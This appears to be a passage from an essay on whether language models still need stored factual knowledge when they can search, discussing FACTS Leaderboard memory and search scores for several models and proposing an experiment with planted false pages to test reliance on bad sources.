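A sceptic could reply that none of this matters much, because a model with a search engine can look up what it has forgotten. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factual tests from Google, seems to support this view. All 15 models scored higher on the questions they could research than on the closed-book ones, though the difference was negligible for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are five of the models' scores, as percentages of questions answered correctly.

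| Model | From memory | With search | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 4.0 |

GPT-5 mini answered only a quarter as many questions from memory as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with search. GPT-5 mini declined two thirds of the memory questions, so it may have stored more facts than its score suggests. Across all 15 models, the correlation between memory and search scores is about 0.5, or about 0.3 without Gemini 3 Pro, which leads on both. So a model can apparently be good at research without storing many obscure facts.

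But the two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't measure how much search helped it. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues reported results with and without search for one group of questions. Earlier Gemini models answered 30% of them without search and 38% with it, a much smaller gain than a reader might infer from the table. These questions took two steps, such as identifying Yoko Ono's spouse and then finding his birthplace, and search tools have probably improved since.

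That example also shows how stored facts can help with a search. A model that remembers that Ono married John Lennon can look up Lennon's birthplace directly, while one that doesn't must first find out whom she married. Gemini 3 Pro fits this pattern, with the highest score from memory and relatively few searches. But Gemini 2.5 Flash made equally few searches and scored less than half as much from memory, so the number of searches is weak evidence.

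Stored facts may matter more when a source is wrong. If a travel site names Lindqvist as the designer of Brannsted's tower, only a model that still recalls that Varnholt designed it has a reason to look for a second source. The model also has to decide to search at all. On the FACTS test, the models searched three to five times per question on average, but in ordinary use a model as overconfident about facts as Qwen3-8B may answer without searching.

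This reply to the sceptic is plausible, but the FACTS results don't test it. To test it, researchers could take facts that a model recalled before reasoning training and separate those it still recalls from those it doesn't. They could then plant a false page about each fact in the model's search results. If stored facts protect a model from bad sources, it should accept the false page more often for the facts it no longer recalls. Giving the original checkpoint the same questions and pages would show whether those facts were already easier to get wrong before reasoning training.
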